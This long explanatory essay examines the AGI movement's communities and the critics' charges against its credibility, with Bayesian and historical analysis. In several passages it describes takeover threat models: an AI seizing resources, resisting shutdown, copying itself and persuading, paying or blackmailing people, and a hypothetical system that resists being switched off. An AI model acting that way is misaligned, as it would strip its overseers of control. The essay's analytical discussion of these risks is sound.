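# The Movement for Artificial General Intelligence: Its Ideas, Its Communities and the Dispute over Its Credibility

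## What the AGI movement is and what its critics claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can do. The AGI movement consists of several overlapping communities that consider AGI achievable and extremely important, whether they hope for it or fear it. They include academic researchers, philosophers, bloggers, philanthropists, the founders of some very large companies, and campaigners who want those companies to stop pursuing AGI. Many of these people warn that advanced AI could kill everyone. Critics reply that these warnings are less credible because the people making them have a peculiar ideology, a faith, or a product to sell.

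### A goal without an agreed definition

The best-known definition of AGI from a company trying to build it comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In its 2018 charter, the term means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work with economic value. This standard is economic, so a system could meet it without being conscious or learning the way a person does.

Other developers define AGI differently. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a preprint on how to settle claims about AGI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each circulate a working definition that suits their own plans and account of the risks. The preprint also cites a survey from two decades ago, before any of these companies existed, that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*,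 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) reported that AI researchers still argue over whether "AGI" has a coherent meaning.

The argument became less academic in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society, the researchers' own association, complains in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test. The paper compares Astra with the many tests that scientists have proposed and concludes that the field generally accepts none of them. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests systems in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The benchmark's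 makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

The science writer George Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the field achieved AGI years ago by some older definitions. By others, today's systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet first.

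Agüera y Arcas also told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI well beyond human ability, or something with a soul. This confusion matters to the dispute over credibility because the most serious warnings mostly concern superintelligence. Neither an executive's announcement of AGI nor a critic's demonstration that a chatbot falls short of it settles whether those warnings are right.

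### The communities

Researchers rallied around the term "AGI" before companies built business plans on it. In the 1990s, when the field was in a slump, a small group of scientists kept talking about machines that could really think. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser that people took anyone who did so for "a nutcase". The group never regarded human ability as the upper limit. The call for papers for *AGI-26*, the AGI Society's 2026 annual conference, still gives the aim as intelligence at the human level "and ultimately beyond".

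Transhumanists hold that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Their more modest aim is to live longer, but some also hope to move their minds into computers. AGI matters to them because it might invent the technology they need.

The rationalist community is a network of people around the website LessWrong and related blogs who want to reason better and have long been concerned with AI. Its central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Many leading safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with drawing them into the field, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Before he came to fear AI, Yudkowsky wrote a teenage essay that called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life", as quoted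 by the columnist Geoff Shullenberger in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (2026).

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It began with causes such as malaria nets and kidney donation, and AI is now among its chief concerns. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who regard improving the long-term future as a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill is the best-known longtermist. According to Ethan Zuckerman's Prospect article *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, MacAskill thinks that even a small chance of AI destroying future generations would make prevention as urgent as the fight against climate change.

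The AI safety community came mainly from these last two groups. It consists of researchers, funders and advocates who focus mostly on severe risks from advanced AI. Many of them work at the companies building the technology.

Those companies, above all OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, hold both the hope and the fear. OpenAI's charter justifies this combination by arguing that a company has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that OpenAI's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. The charter also promises that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief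 executive, Sam Altman (2026), foresees flourishing on a scale that is hard to imagine now, but warns that nothing guarantees it.

Accelerationists have less patience with worries about AI. They want it developed as fast as possible and consider delay itself a harm. Many of them use the label "effective accelerationism" (e/acc). Campaigners for a pause take the opposite position. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and groups such as PauseAI have since protested outside AI companies' offices to demand a pause.

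The movement has little unity on policy, since accelerationists and pause campaigners want opposite laws. But they share a forecast that machines can overtake people at most mental work, perhaps soon, and that what happens next will shape everything after it. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and one of the movement's fiercest critics, thinks they share far more. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres places "doomers" and accelerationists within a single futuristic faith. Elsewhere Torres has called the accelerationists' and effective altruists' visions of the future "more or less identical".

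That may be fair to many of the founders and philosophers. It is less fair to the pause campaigners who reject any posthuman future and want the present to continue. Agreeing that a technology will be powerful unites people much less than agreeing on its purpose, and some of the criticism confuses the two.

### The risk claims

The risk claims are that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The usual argument starts from the premise that AI companies are trying to build systems that out-think people at nearly everything, and might succeed. Engineers train such systems instead of writing out their goals line by line, and nobody has a reliable way to ensure that a system ends up with the goals its makers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather power and resist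 anyone who tried to switch it off. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the standard illustration, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which converts everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. Competition increases the danger, and OpenAI's charter expresses concern about a race late in development "without time for adequate safety precautions". People who accept the argument differ widely on the odds, with some thinking disaster nearly certain and others putting the chance at a few per cent, which they consider enough to act on. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

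### Four charges

Many of the critics belong to the AI ethics community, researchers and advocates who work mainly on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. They have technical objections to the risk claims, but much of their case is about the people who make those claims. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists motives, incentives and values, alongside scientific standing, among the things that researchers contest about AGI claims. Four charges recur in the critics' case against the people making the risk claims.

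One criticism is that the movement has a shared ideology with bad roots. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they consider a single bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the drive for AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. It also claims that eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among those building AGI, and that they use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. This last claim extends the criticism from the wish to build AGI to the warnings about it.

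Some critics see the AGI movement as a faith, though its adherents consider it a science. Nathalie Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, describes a "cult of AI" whose believers expect to upload their consciousness, merge it with AGI and succeed *Homo sapiens*. She argues that politicians and journalists now accept the cult's conclusions as settled fact, including that AI is the most transformative technology of all time, while politely ignoring the beliefs that produced them. She criticizes billionaires such as Elon Musk and their promises more than the people who warn of extinction. She also describes AGI and superintelligence together as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". Some people in the movement do talk this way, but OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most paid work, which requires none of those traits.

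A more sociological criticism is that the movement is a closed community that checks its own work. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, makes this case. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examines four places where that community forms: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper begins with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argues on the forums, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. The student never needs to persuade anyone outside the community along the way.

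An article in Transformer describes how researchers join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong. They must earn the trust of existing members, typically by first posting good work on LessWrong; doing alignment research for a living is not enough. There are reasons for publishing on forums. Even the fastest conferences take around three months to publish a paper, which is slow for this field, and peer review in computer science has become so poor that some overworked reviewers leave the job to ChatGPT. But the article concludes that ideas are not getting the scrutiny they deserve. Its publisher is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, so the movement's enemies are not the only ones making this complaint.

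The last charge, from the same article, is that the warnings serve companies. Tobacco firms denied that their product was dangerous, but AI companies, according to Transformer, "weaponize" the danger. Their executives warn that powerful models could be catastrophic, present their own firm as the responsible one, and conclude that it must build the technology quickly before someone worse does. Such warnings both advertise the product's power and justify the race to build it. However, the warnings could still be true even if companies benefit from them.

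The four charges fit together less neatly than they do in polemics. Unlike a marketing ploy, a cult needs believers, and Zuckerman, who uses Gebru and Torres's acronym to criticise the ideas behind it, writes in Prospect that both doomers and accelerationists are sincere. The cult and marketing charges could both be true of different people, or even of one industry, if investors reward founders whose sincere convictions happen to make good marketing. Still, evidence that the executives mean what they say would strengthen the cult charge and weaken the simplest version of the marketing charge.

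### Two questions

The subject here is the community's epistemic standing, meaning how much its saying something should raise our confidence that it is true. This is a separate question from whether its claims about risk are true. It matters to legislators and voters because they cannot check every argument and experiment themselves, so a good deal depends on whom they believe. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* calls an understanding of the community's culture "crucial to evaluating these claims".

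The community's credibility affects how much its warnings should change someone's estimate of the danger. Suppose a person who has never heard the warnings puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%. If the community is five times as likely to raise the alarm when the danger is real as when it is not, hearing the alarm should raise that estimate to about 9%. If ideology, faith, groupthink or money would make the community equally likely to raise it either way, the estimate should stay at 2%, and anyone who had already gone up to 9% on the community's word should return to 2%. To push the estimate below 2%, a critic would have to make the much stranger case that the community is less likely to warn of a danger when it is real.

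## When the origin of a belief counts against it

Each of the four charges against the AGI movement moves from a fact about some people to a conclusion about their beliefs. Logicians distrust that step, because treating the origin of a belief as proof that it is false is the genetic fallacy. In the standard example, August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is a poor reason to believe that benzene is a ring, but the molecule is one, and chemists accept this because of experimental evidence.

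The rationalist community's past makes the fallacy tempting. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) accuses the community of having incubated "salvation stories, abusive experiments, race science, and an affection for autocracy". Even if all of that is accurate, AI could still be dangerous. Duncan, a software engineer, argues only that the history matters because the community's alumni now want the public to trust them about AI.

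### Debunking without refuting

A debunking argument is an attempt to show that a belief is unjustified because its causes would have produced it whether or not it were true. The philosopher Guy Kahane gave the usual form, which has two premises, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds the belief. The other is that this process does not track the truth. If both premises are true and the person has no other grounds for the belief, it is unjustified.

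Richard Joyce, another philosopher, imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Suppose a woman discovers that somebody once slipped her this pill, and that her confidence about Waterloo comes from nothing else. Her belief is true, but she should suspend judgement until she has looked it up, because the pill would have given her the same conviction if Napoleon had won. Her discovery gives her no reason to think that he did win. A debunking argument can therefore succeed where the genetic fallacy fails, because it challenges the believer's justification without concluding that the belief is false.

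Every belief has causes, so a critic can't discredit a belief just by identifying its cause. A physics student believes in electrons because of lectures and exams, but physicists would have given different lectures if the experiments had come out differently. What sustains a belief now also matters. Someone who first worried about AI because of a science-fiction novel may since have spent ten years testing AI systems, and a critic would have to explain away the influence of that work as well as that of the novel.

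Such arguments are most often careless about their causal premise. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had suggested that technologists who fear a ruthless superintelligence are really describing their own companies, "a devil in their own image". The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, one of the rationalists' best-known writers, parodied the method on his blog Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He wrote that superstar physicists, who draw money away from the humanities, naturally imagine stars that suck up everything around them and call them black holes. Black holes exist, though, and one can easily find a likeness between any theory and the lives of its theorists, so finding one is very weak evidence that the lives produced the theory.

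### What a biased witness is worth

Most people have neither trained a language model nor worked through the technical papers, so they encounter the risk claims as testimony. Philosophers disagree about why testimony justifies belief. David Hume thought that we trust reports because experience has taught us that they usually match the facts. Thomas Reid thought that we trust them by default and stop when we find a reason to. On either view, if we learn that a speaker would have made the same claim regardless of the facts, the speaker's word no longer supports it.

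Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much support there was to remove. Suppose that a hearer gives a claim a 5% chance of being true before anyone speaks. A fairly reliable source would assert it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. After the source asserts it, the probability is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135, or about 30%.

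If 50 of 1,000 claims of this kind are true, and the source asserts 40 of the true ones and 95 of the 950 false ones, then 40 of its 135 assertions are correct.

Now suppose that the source has a strong prior commitment, and would assert a claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. It asserts 45 of the 50 true claims and 760 of the 950 false ones. Only 45 of its 805 assertions are correct, so the hearer's estimate rises only from 5% to about 5.6%. The source's bias makes its testimony almost worthless as evidence, but does not show that the claim is false.

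The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is eight to one for the reliable source and nine to eight for the committed one. A passionate, strange and well-paid source can still be worth hearing if it would have stayed quiet had the danger been absent. Silence from a source that habitually raises alarms is also informative. With the same numbers, the estimate would fall from 5% to about 2.6% if the committed source did not assert the claim.

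Hearers seldom know which kind of source they have. A hearer who thinks the two kinds equally likely should settle at about 9%, much closer to the lower figure than the higher, because the committed source would make so many more false assertions. This result favours the critics, because a serious suspicion that the AI safety community is biased is enough to remove most of the weight of its testimony, even without proof.

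Agreement among several people adds little evidence if they all learned the belief from the same source. One reliable source would raise the estimate from 5% to about 30%, and a second who reached the claim separately would raise it to about 77%. If the second merely repeats the first, the estimate stays at about 30%. A person who learned the belief from the first source but might have noticed a mistake falls between these extremes. After hearing the first source, such a person might agree with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.8 if it were false. Their agreement would then raise the estimate from 30% to about 33%.

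Leading researchers in the field often credit Yudkowsky's writings with bringing them into it, so their number is weaker evidence for his views than it would be if each had reached them independently. But a convert who spends years on research that could have gone against Yudkowsky gains some independence, and their agreement should be discounted less. The same discount applies to critics, since a hundred people who learned about TESCREAL from Gebru and Torres did not reach their views through a hundred separate investigations.

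### Judging experts from the outside

A layperson faced with two disagreeing experts seems stuck, since judging between them would take the expertise that the layperson lacks. The philosopher Alvin Goldman addressed this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), and named five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- the arguments that the rival experts give for their own views and against each other's
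- how many other experts agree with each side
- what people who can assess expertise, including those who award credentials, think of the rivals
- the rivals' interests and biases
- their track records.

Goldman knew that a novice often cannot check an expert's premises. But the novice can watch whether one side keeps answering objections while the other ignores them. Even this is risky, because a quick debater may look like a better thinker. Goldman also warned against judging a view by how many people hold it. He gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds no support to the guru's view, however many of them there are.

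He thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. People who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether one occurs on the predicted day. The most important prediction, human extinction, cannot be confirmed this way because no one would survive to see it come true. Outsiders have to rely on the community's record on related questions, such as how fast AI would improve.

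Credentials are also less help than usual. No profession certifies expertise in predicting human extinction, and a machine-learning researcher may understand how a system learns without having any special knowledge of how governments would respond to it. The question of expertise arose in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public note. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Some of his detractors misstated how long he had worked at Anthropic, and others called him a Democratic operative. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers extinction by 2030 a fantasy, but he defended Coxon against these attacks. Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* that Coxon could testify to common thinking inside the two companies, but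 that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise.

Marcus's distinction is useful because Coxon's testimony is good evidence that his colleagues are sincere, but much weaker evidence about whether they are right.

Both sides have interests at stake. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to want AI left unregulated amplified the attacks that followed Coxon's resignation. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. A reader who discounts every speaker with a stake will have few left to listen to and will need another way to decide.

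### The view from inside and the view from outside

The best-known attempt to tell people how to decide is *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb that October. It still circulates, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it last June. Matthew Graves answered the talk point by point for Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

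Cegłowski began by summarizing the case for alarm made in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Minds exist, and they are made of ordinary matter. Many kinds of mind are possible, including some far cleverer than ours. Computers can still get much faster, and an artificial mind would work at their speed. Whatever its goals, it would try to improve itself. If all this is right, a machine that reached human ability might soon far exceed it.

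Cegłowski asked the audience to imagine visitors in robes and beads who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. The inside view is to consider their arguments on the merits, and after an hour these may seem unanswerable. The outside view is to notice that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and to conclude that they are a cult whatever they say. Cegłowski said he wanted the outside view because radio shows about UFOs had once terrified him so much that he pulled over while driving home through the Vermont woods. He also borrowed Alexander's idea that people who are easily persuaded have good reason to distrust the feeling of being persuaded. As a young man, Alexander had found one crackpot history after another convincing until he noticed that they contradicted each other.

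Cegłowski made eleven inside arguments, using jokes to raise real objections. He argued that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, so a vast advantage in intelligence need not bring control, especially to a program without a body. Graves replied that a program with an internet connection could hire someone to fetch the cat. It could also trade shares, rent more computers and copy itself, and people would be easier than cats to persuade, pay or blackmail. Cegłowski also cited the Australian soldiers who used machine guns against emus in the 1930s and failed to defeat them. Graves thought that repeated encounters favour the more adaptable side, and noted that people's methods against rats have improved since they relied on clubs.

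They also disagreed about motives. Cegłowski expected a complex mind to have complex motives, so he thought a paperclip maximiser would probably write poems about paperclips. He also doubted that intelligence brings ambition, since the cleverest person he ever met, a former roommate, mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft. Graves answered that a system that ranks plans by how many paperclips they should yield will build a factory rather than write a poem, however well it understands poetry. He allowed that engineers might build machines with limited goals, but thought this would take deliberate effort, because "as much as possible" is easier to specify than "enough".

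One of Cegłowski's arguments helps his opponents. He said people cannot even build a secure webcam, so they are unlikely to write a set of values that survives thousands of rounds of self-redesign. This casts doubt on a proposed remedy without showing that the danger is small. Graves agreed with much of it, and wanted systems with limited tasks that would tolerate their designers' mistakes. Another of Cegłowski's arguments has aged badly. He observed that AI was succeeding by feeding huge amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks, and took this as a sign that runaway improvement was remote. He described the method accurately but underestimated how far it would go.

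Cegłowski's eleven outside arguments concern what the idea does to people who accept it. He argues that believers come to think the fate of the universe depends on them, pick up other odd beliefs, such as that we live in a simulation, and may start to treat people as pawns. He called the result "Religion 2.0" and, in another line that Boing Boing quotes, "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment.

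Graves's general answer to all of these was that a good argument should work better against false claims than against true ones. If one clown says that 2 + 2 = 4 and another says that 2 + 2 = 5, calling them clowns works equally well against both, but showing that a statement implies 0 = 1 works only against the second. An insult that fits the true claim and the false one equally well has a ratio of one in Bayes' rule, so it should not change anyone's mind. Graves added that a sceptic who relied on the history of human delusion would have bet against the Wright brothers, and would have dismissed the crop scientist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives.

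Cegłowski's own opening story supports Graves here. In 1945 the physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the first atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. They too lived in a remote compound and talked about the end of the world. To an outsider they would have looked much like the people in robes, but they differed in having calculated whether the atmosphere could ignite.

Even so, Graves overgeneralised. He granted that it is reasonable to lower one's estimate when an idea looks cranky, but held that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that the speaker's appearance hardly matters once a listener has heard the arguments. This is true only if the listener can judge the arguments. Goldman's novice cannot, and neither could the younger Alexander, who had heard the crackpots' arguments and found them excellent. Graves was advising people who could do the technical work,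 while Cegłowski was advising people who knew they could not. Cegłowski's advice is a sound rule for when to withhold belief, but he is wrong to treat it as a finding about machines.

Graves also listed five propositions and said that giving up any one of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One was that a system can grow more powerful without growing more benevolent. Another was that self-improvement can feed on itself, with doubling times "closer to weeks than to years". People who hold a belief because it meets an emotional need do not usually list what would lead them to give it up, though such a list counts for more if the person who wrote it later checks it against events.

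### Pinker against Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker and Alexander disagreed about AI for years before they fell out over it. In June 2022 they joined an email debate about whether language models would keep getting more capable as they grew larger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) that Pinker's side was more struck by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more struck by its abilities.

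Pinker soon extended his criticism to the believers. In a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people worried about extinction from AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit was to pile one dubious assumption on another in a long chain of abstract reasoning. The remark about membership is guilt by association, but the objection to long chains is a fair criticism of method that anyone can check against the arguments. If an argument has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the whole chain has about a 33% chance of holding. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that doom is certain, but it doesn't justify ignoring the possibility.

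On September 20, 2026, after some of Pinker's posts on social media, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Alexander complained that Pinker had said, or had boosted others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy and that they are paranoid. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that staged debates reward zingers and dominance and settle nothing. He apologised for any offence but denied having called Alexander names. He still thought most doom scenarios preposterous, but insisted that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

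In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed with Pinker in principle that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing dishonourable. He then promised to answer Pinker's arguments about AI before impugning his honour, clearly distinguishing the two.

Pinker's first argument about AI was that the doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks of an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that has to learn about the world by observation and experiment, as people do. Alexander replied that his case doesn't depend on such a scale. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody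 has a good reason to think progress will stop just below the human level. He added that psychologists have found a general factor behind the mental abilities of people, rats and other primates. Something similar seems to hold for language models, since the ones that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets.

Alexander has the stronger argument on the narrow point that a machine could outdo people at most mental work without being omniscient or equally good at everything. But Pinker's point about observation and experiment still holds, and it bears on how quickly a clever system could turn thought into power. We cannot infer that speed, or what the system would want, from rising general ability alone.

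Alexander also reviewed Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums, and in 2023 he doubted that chatbots would improve exponentially. Alexander noted that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This argument is about a person, but it is legitimate because a track record is one of the things Goldman tells novices to look at. It weakens Pinker's doubts about what AI will be able to do, but has much less bearing on his doubts about whether a capable AI would kill anyone.

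Pinker replied on November 23 with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with a scene from "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which an AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. He calls such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase the essayist Hollis Robbins quotes in a satirical scorecard of the quarrel. A few days later, Pinker repeated the complaint to the podcaster Michael Shermer in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026).

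He is right that these percentages are not based on a record of past extinctions, but neither is any other starting figure, including a sceptic's 1%. When the starting point is a guess, it is more useful to argue about which observations should change it, and by how much.

In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) writes in Rand's voice and complains of "more evasion than quarrel". By this account, both men think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, but they disagree about whether people would keep control of the machines. Pinker is reassured because AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. Their characters are irrelevant to this disagreement, which is about engineering, economics and human nature.

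### What an origin critique must show

A critic who wants to set aside the AGI movement's warnings because of its origins has to establish four claims, each of which could turn out to be false.

The critic must show that commitments, not evidence, produced the belief. A resemblance between AI forecasts and religious prophecy does not show this, as Alexander's black hole example makes clear. Better evidence would be believers who stay just as confident when the facts change, or who cannot name a result that would change their minds. The critic's case would also be stronger if it explained why the same commitments lead to opposite conclusions. Accelerationists want to speed up AI development, yet they often share the transhumanist hopes of people who fear AI, so those hopes cannot be enough to produce the fear.

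The origin of a belief counts against it only if people without the same commitments do not reach it. If specialists with no attachment to transhumanism or effective altruism look at the same technology and also worry, the ideology does not explain the belief. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a survey in which many AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, took the risk seriously. A critic can reasonably answer that some of these outsiders picked up the worry from the community's own books and essays, but this requires evidence about where they got it.

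It also matters whether the community corrects its mistakes. Scientists have always had odd motives, including vanity and ambition, and science works when other people catch the resulting errors. Critics therefore have to show that errors survive among safety researchers, because dissenters leave or keep quiet or because nobody outside reads the work, rather than just that these researchers began with a passion for the far future. Ahmed and colleagues, and an article in Transformer, make this kind of complaint about research that circulates on the community's own forums. Their complaints are therefore more damaging than most of what critics have written about robots and the Rapture.

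Finally, the origin of a belief counts against it only if there is no independent evidence for it. Suppose a laboratory finds that a trained system resists attempts to switch it off. The researchers' hopes of living forever may have influenced which test they ran and how excitedly they wrote it up. But if a team without those hopes repeats the test and the system still resists, the first team's hopes no longer matter.

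## The historical record: from mailing lists to AI companies

To argue that a commitment produced a belief, a critic needs to know how the believers came to hold that belief. The AGI movement is easier to study than most because its members argued on mailing lists and kept the archives, and their organisations published plans, conference programmes and tax returns. These records are good evidence of who met, funded and hired whom, but weaker evidence of what those people believed, since people write plans to attract money and programmes to attract attendees. The records also can't settle whether the beliefs were true.

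### Warnings from before the movement

People worried about machines taking over long before there was a movement. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of such ideas, begins in 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler feared that machines would replace people as the planet's dominant agents and recommended that people give up machines. In 1951 Alan Turing described how intelligent computers might learn and improve, and expected that they would eventually take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

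In 1974 the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi considered what it would take to satisfy Wiener. A perfectly safe robot would need to know what people want in every situation that might arise. Versenyi thought that only a robot with the same body and mind as a human being could know this, and such a robot would be much less useful.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, explained how a machine might get so far ahead of people. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. By 1970 he was proposing an association to study the consequences. He thought such a machine would probably outwit anyone who tried to switch it off, so its designers would have to get its motives right. Good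 had opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In private notes from 1998, which the writer James Barrat later published, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

Muehlhauser also found early versions of the argument for racing to build AI. In 1966 the writer C. Maxwell Cade predicted that a country led by a superior machine would dominate the rest, and that somebody would therefore inevitably build one, forcing other governments to follow or submit. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that people might have to rush towards AI, despite its dangers, to protect themselves from other threats.

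None of these people could have got the worry from LessWrong or effective altruism, so a person can have it without sharing those communities' beliefs. But Muehlhauser's timeline is poor evidence of how often people reach it independently. Turing and Good were colleagues, and several of the other entries are novels and plays. Muehlhauser ran Yudkowsky's institute when he compiled the timeline, and he was collecting new arguments for alarm. He did not count the scientists who thought about the same machines and weren't alarmed.

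### The Extropians

The Extropians were libertarian-leaning transhumanists who wanted longer lives, greater intelligence and as few limits on technology as possible. Their mailing list opened in 1991. Joining it is weak evidence that a person shared these views. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks.

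Muehlhauser credits the list with hundreds of discussions in which members proposed ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed in public. Historians cannot check much of this. Muehlhauser wrote that subscribers had agreed to keep everything before 1998 private, although a reader pointed out that the archive he had found also held posts from 1996 and 1997. The surviving posts suggest a range of views. In September 1998, for example, Hanson noted that both he and Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropians, disputed the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's claims about the timing of the singularity, the point at which machines become intelligent enough to make progress too fast for people to follow.

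Some writers credit this small group with great influence. Jon Evans, in *Extropia's Children Redux* (2023), traces rationalism, cryptocurrencies, effective altruism and modern AI philosophy to the Extropians' mailing list. The newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)* goes further and attributes "the entire way we talk about AI" to about fifty transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists, mostly around San Francisco. Max More made a narrower claim in the newsletter of Roots of Progress, a group that promotes technological progress. He wrote that most of current transhumanism grew from the Extropians and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part.

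Evans's claim about Yudkowsky's institute is well supported, since Yudkowsky met his co-founder Brian Atkins on the list. But the essay's claim about "the entire way we talk" is wrong if it covers the arguments as well as the vocabulary, because Good had described the intelligence explosion, and the trouble with switching it off, two decades before the list existed.

### An institute that changed its mind

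On January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky, who was twenty, announced *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) to the Extropians. He wanted volunteers to write open-source AI software that would lead to an AI industry and eventually to a machine that could improve itself. "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010," he wrote. The plan had chapters on raising money, spreading "the right memes" and dealing with opposition. In May he followed it with *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), a design for a self-improving machine, and told the list, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He signed the message as a member of More's Extropy Institute.

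That July, Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky later wrote in a note added to the plan that much of it was already obsolete. The institute had given up on open-source development and might not need to start an industry, because it now expected a private team to design the machine.

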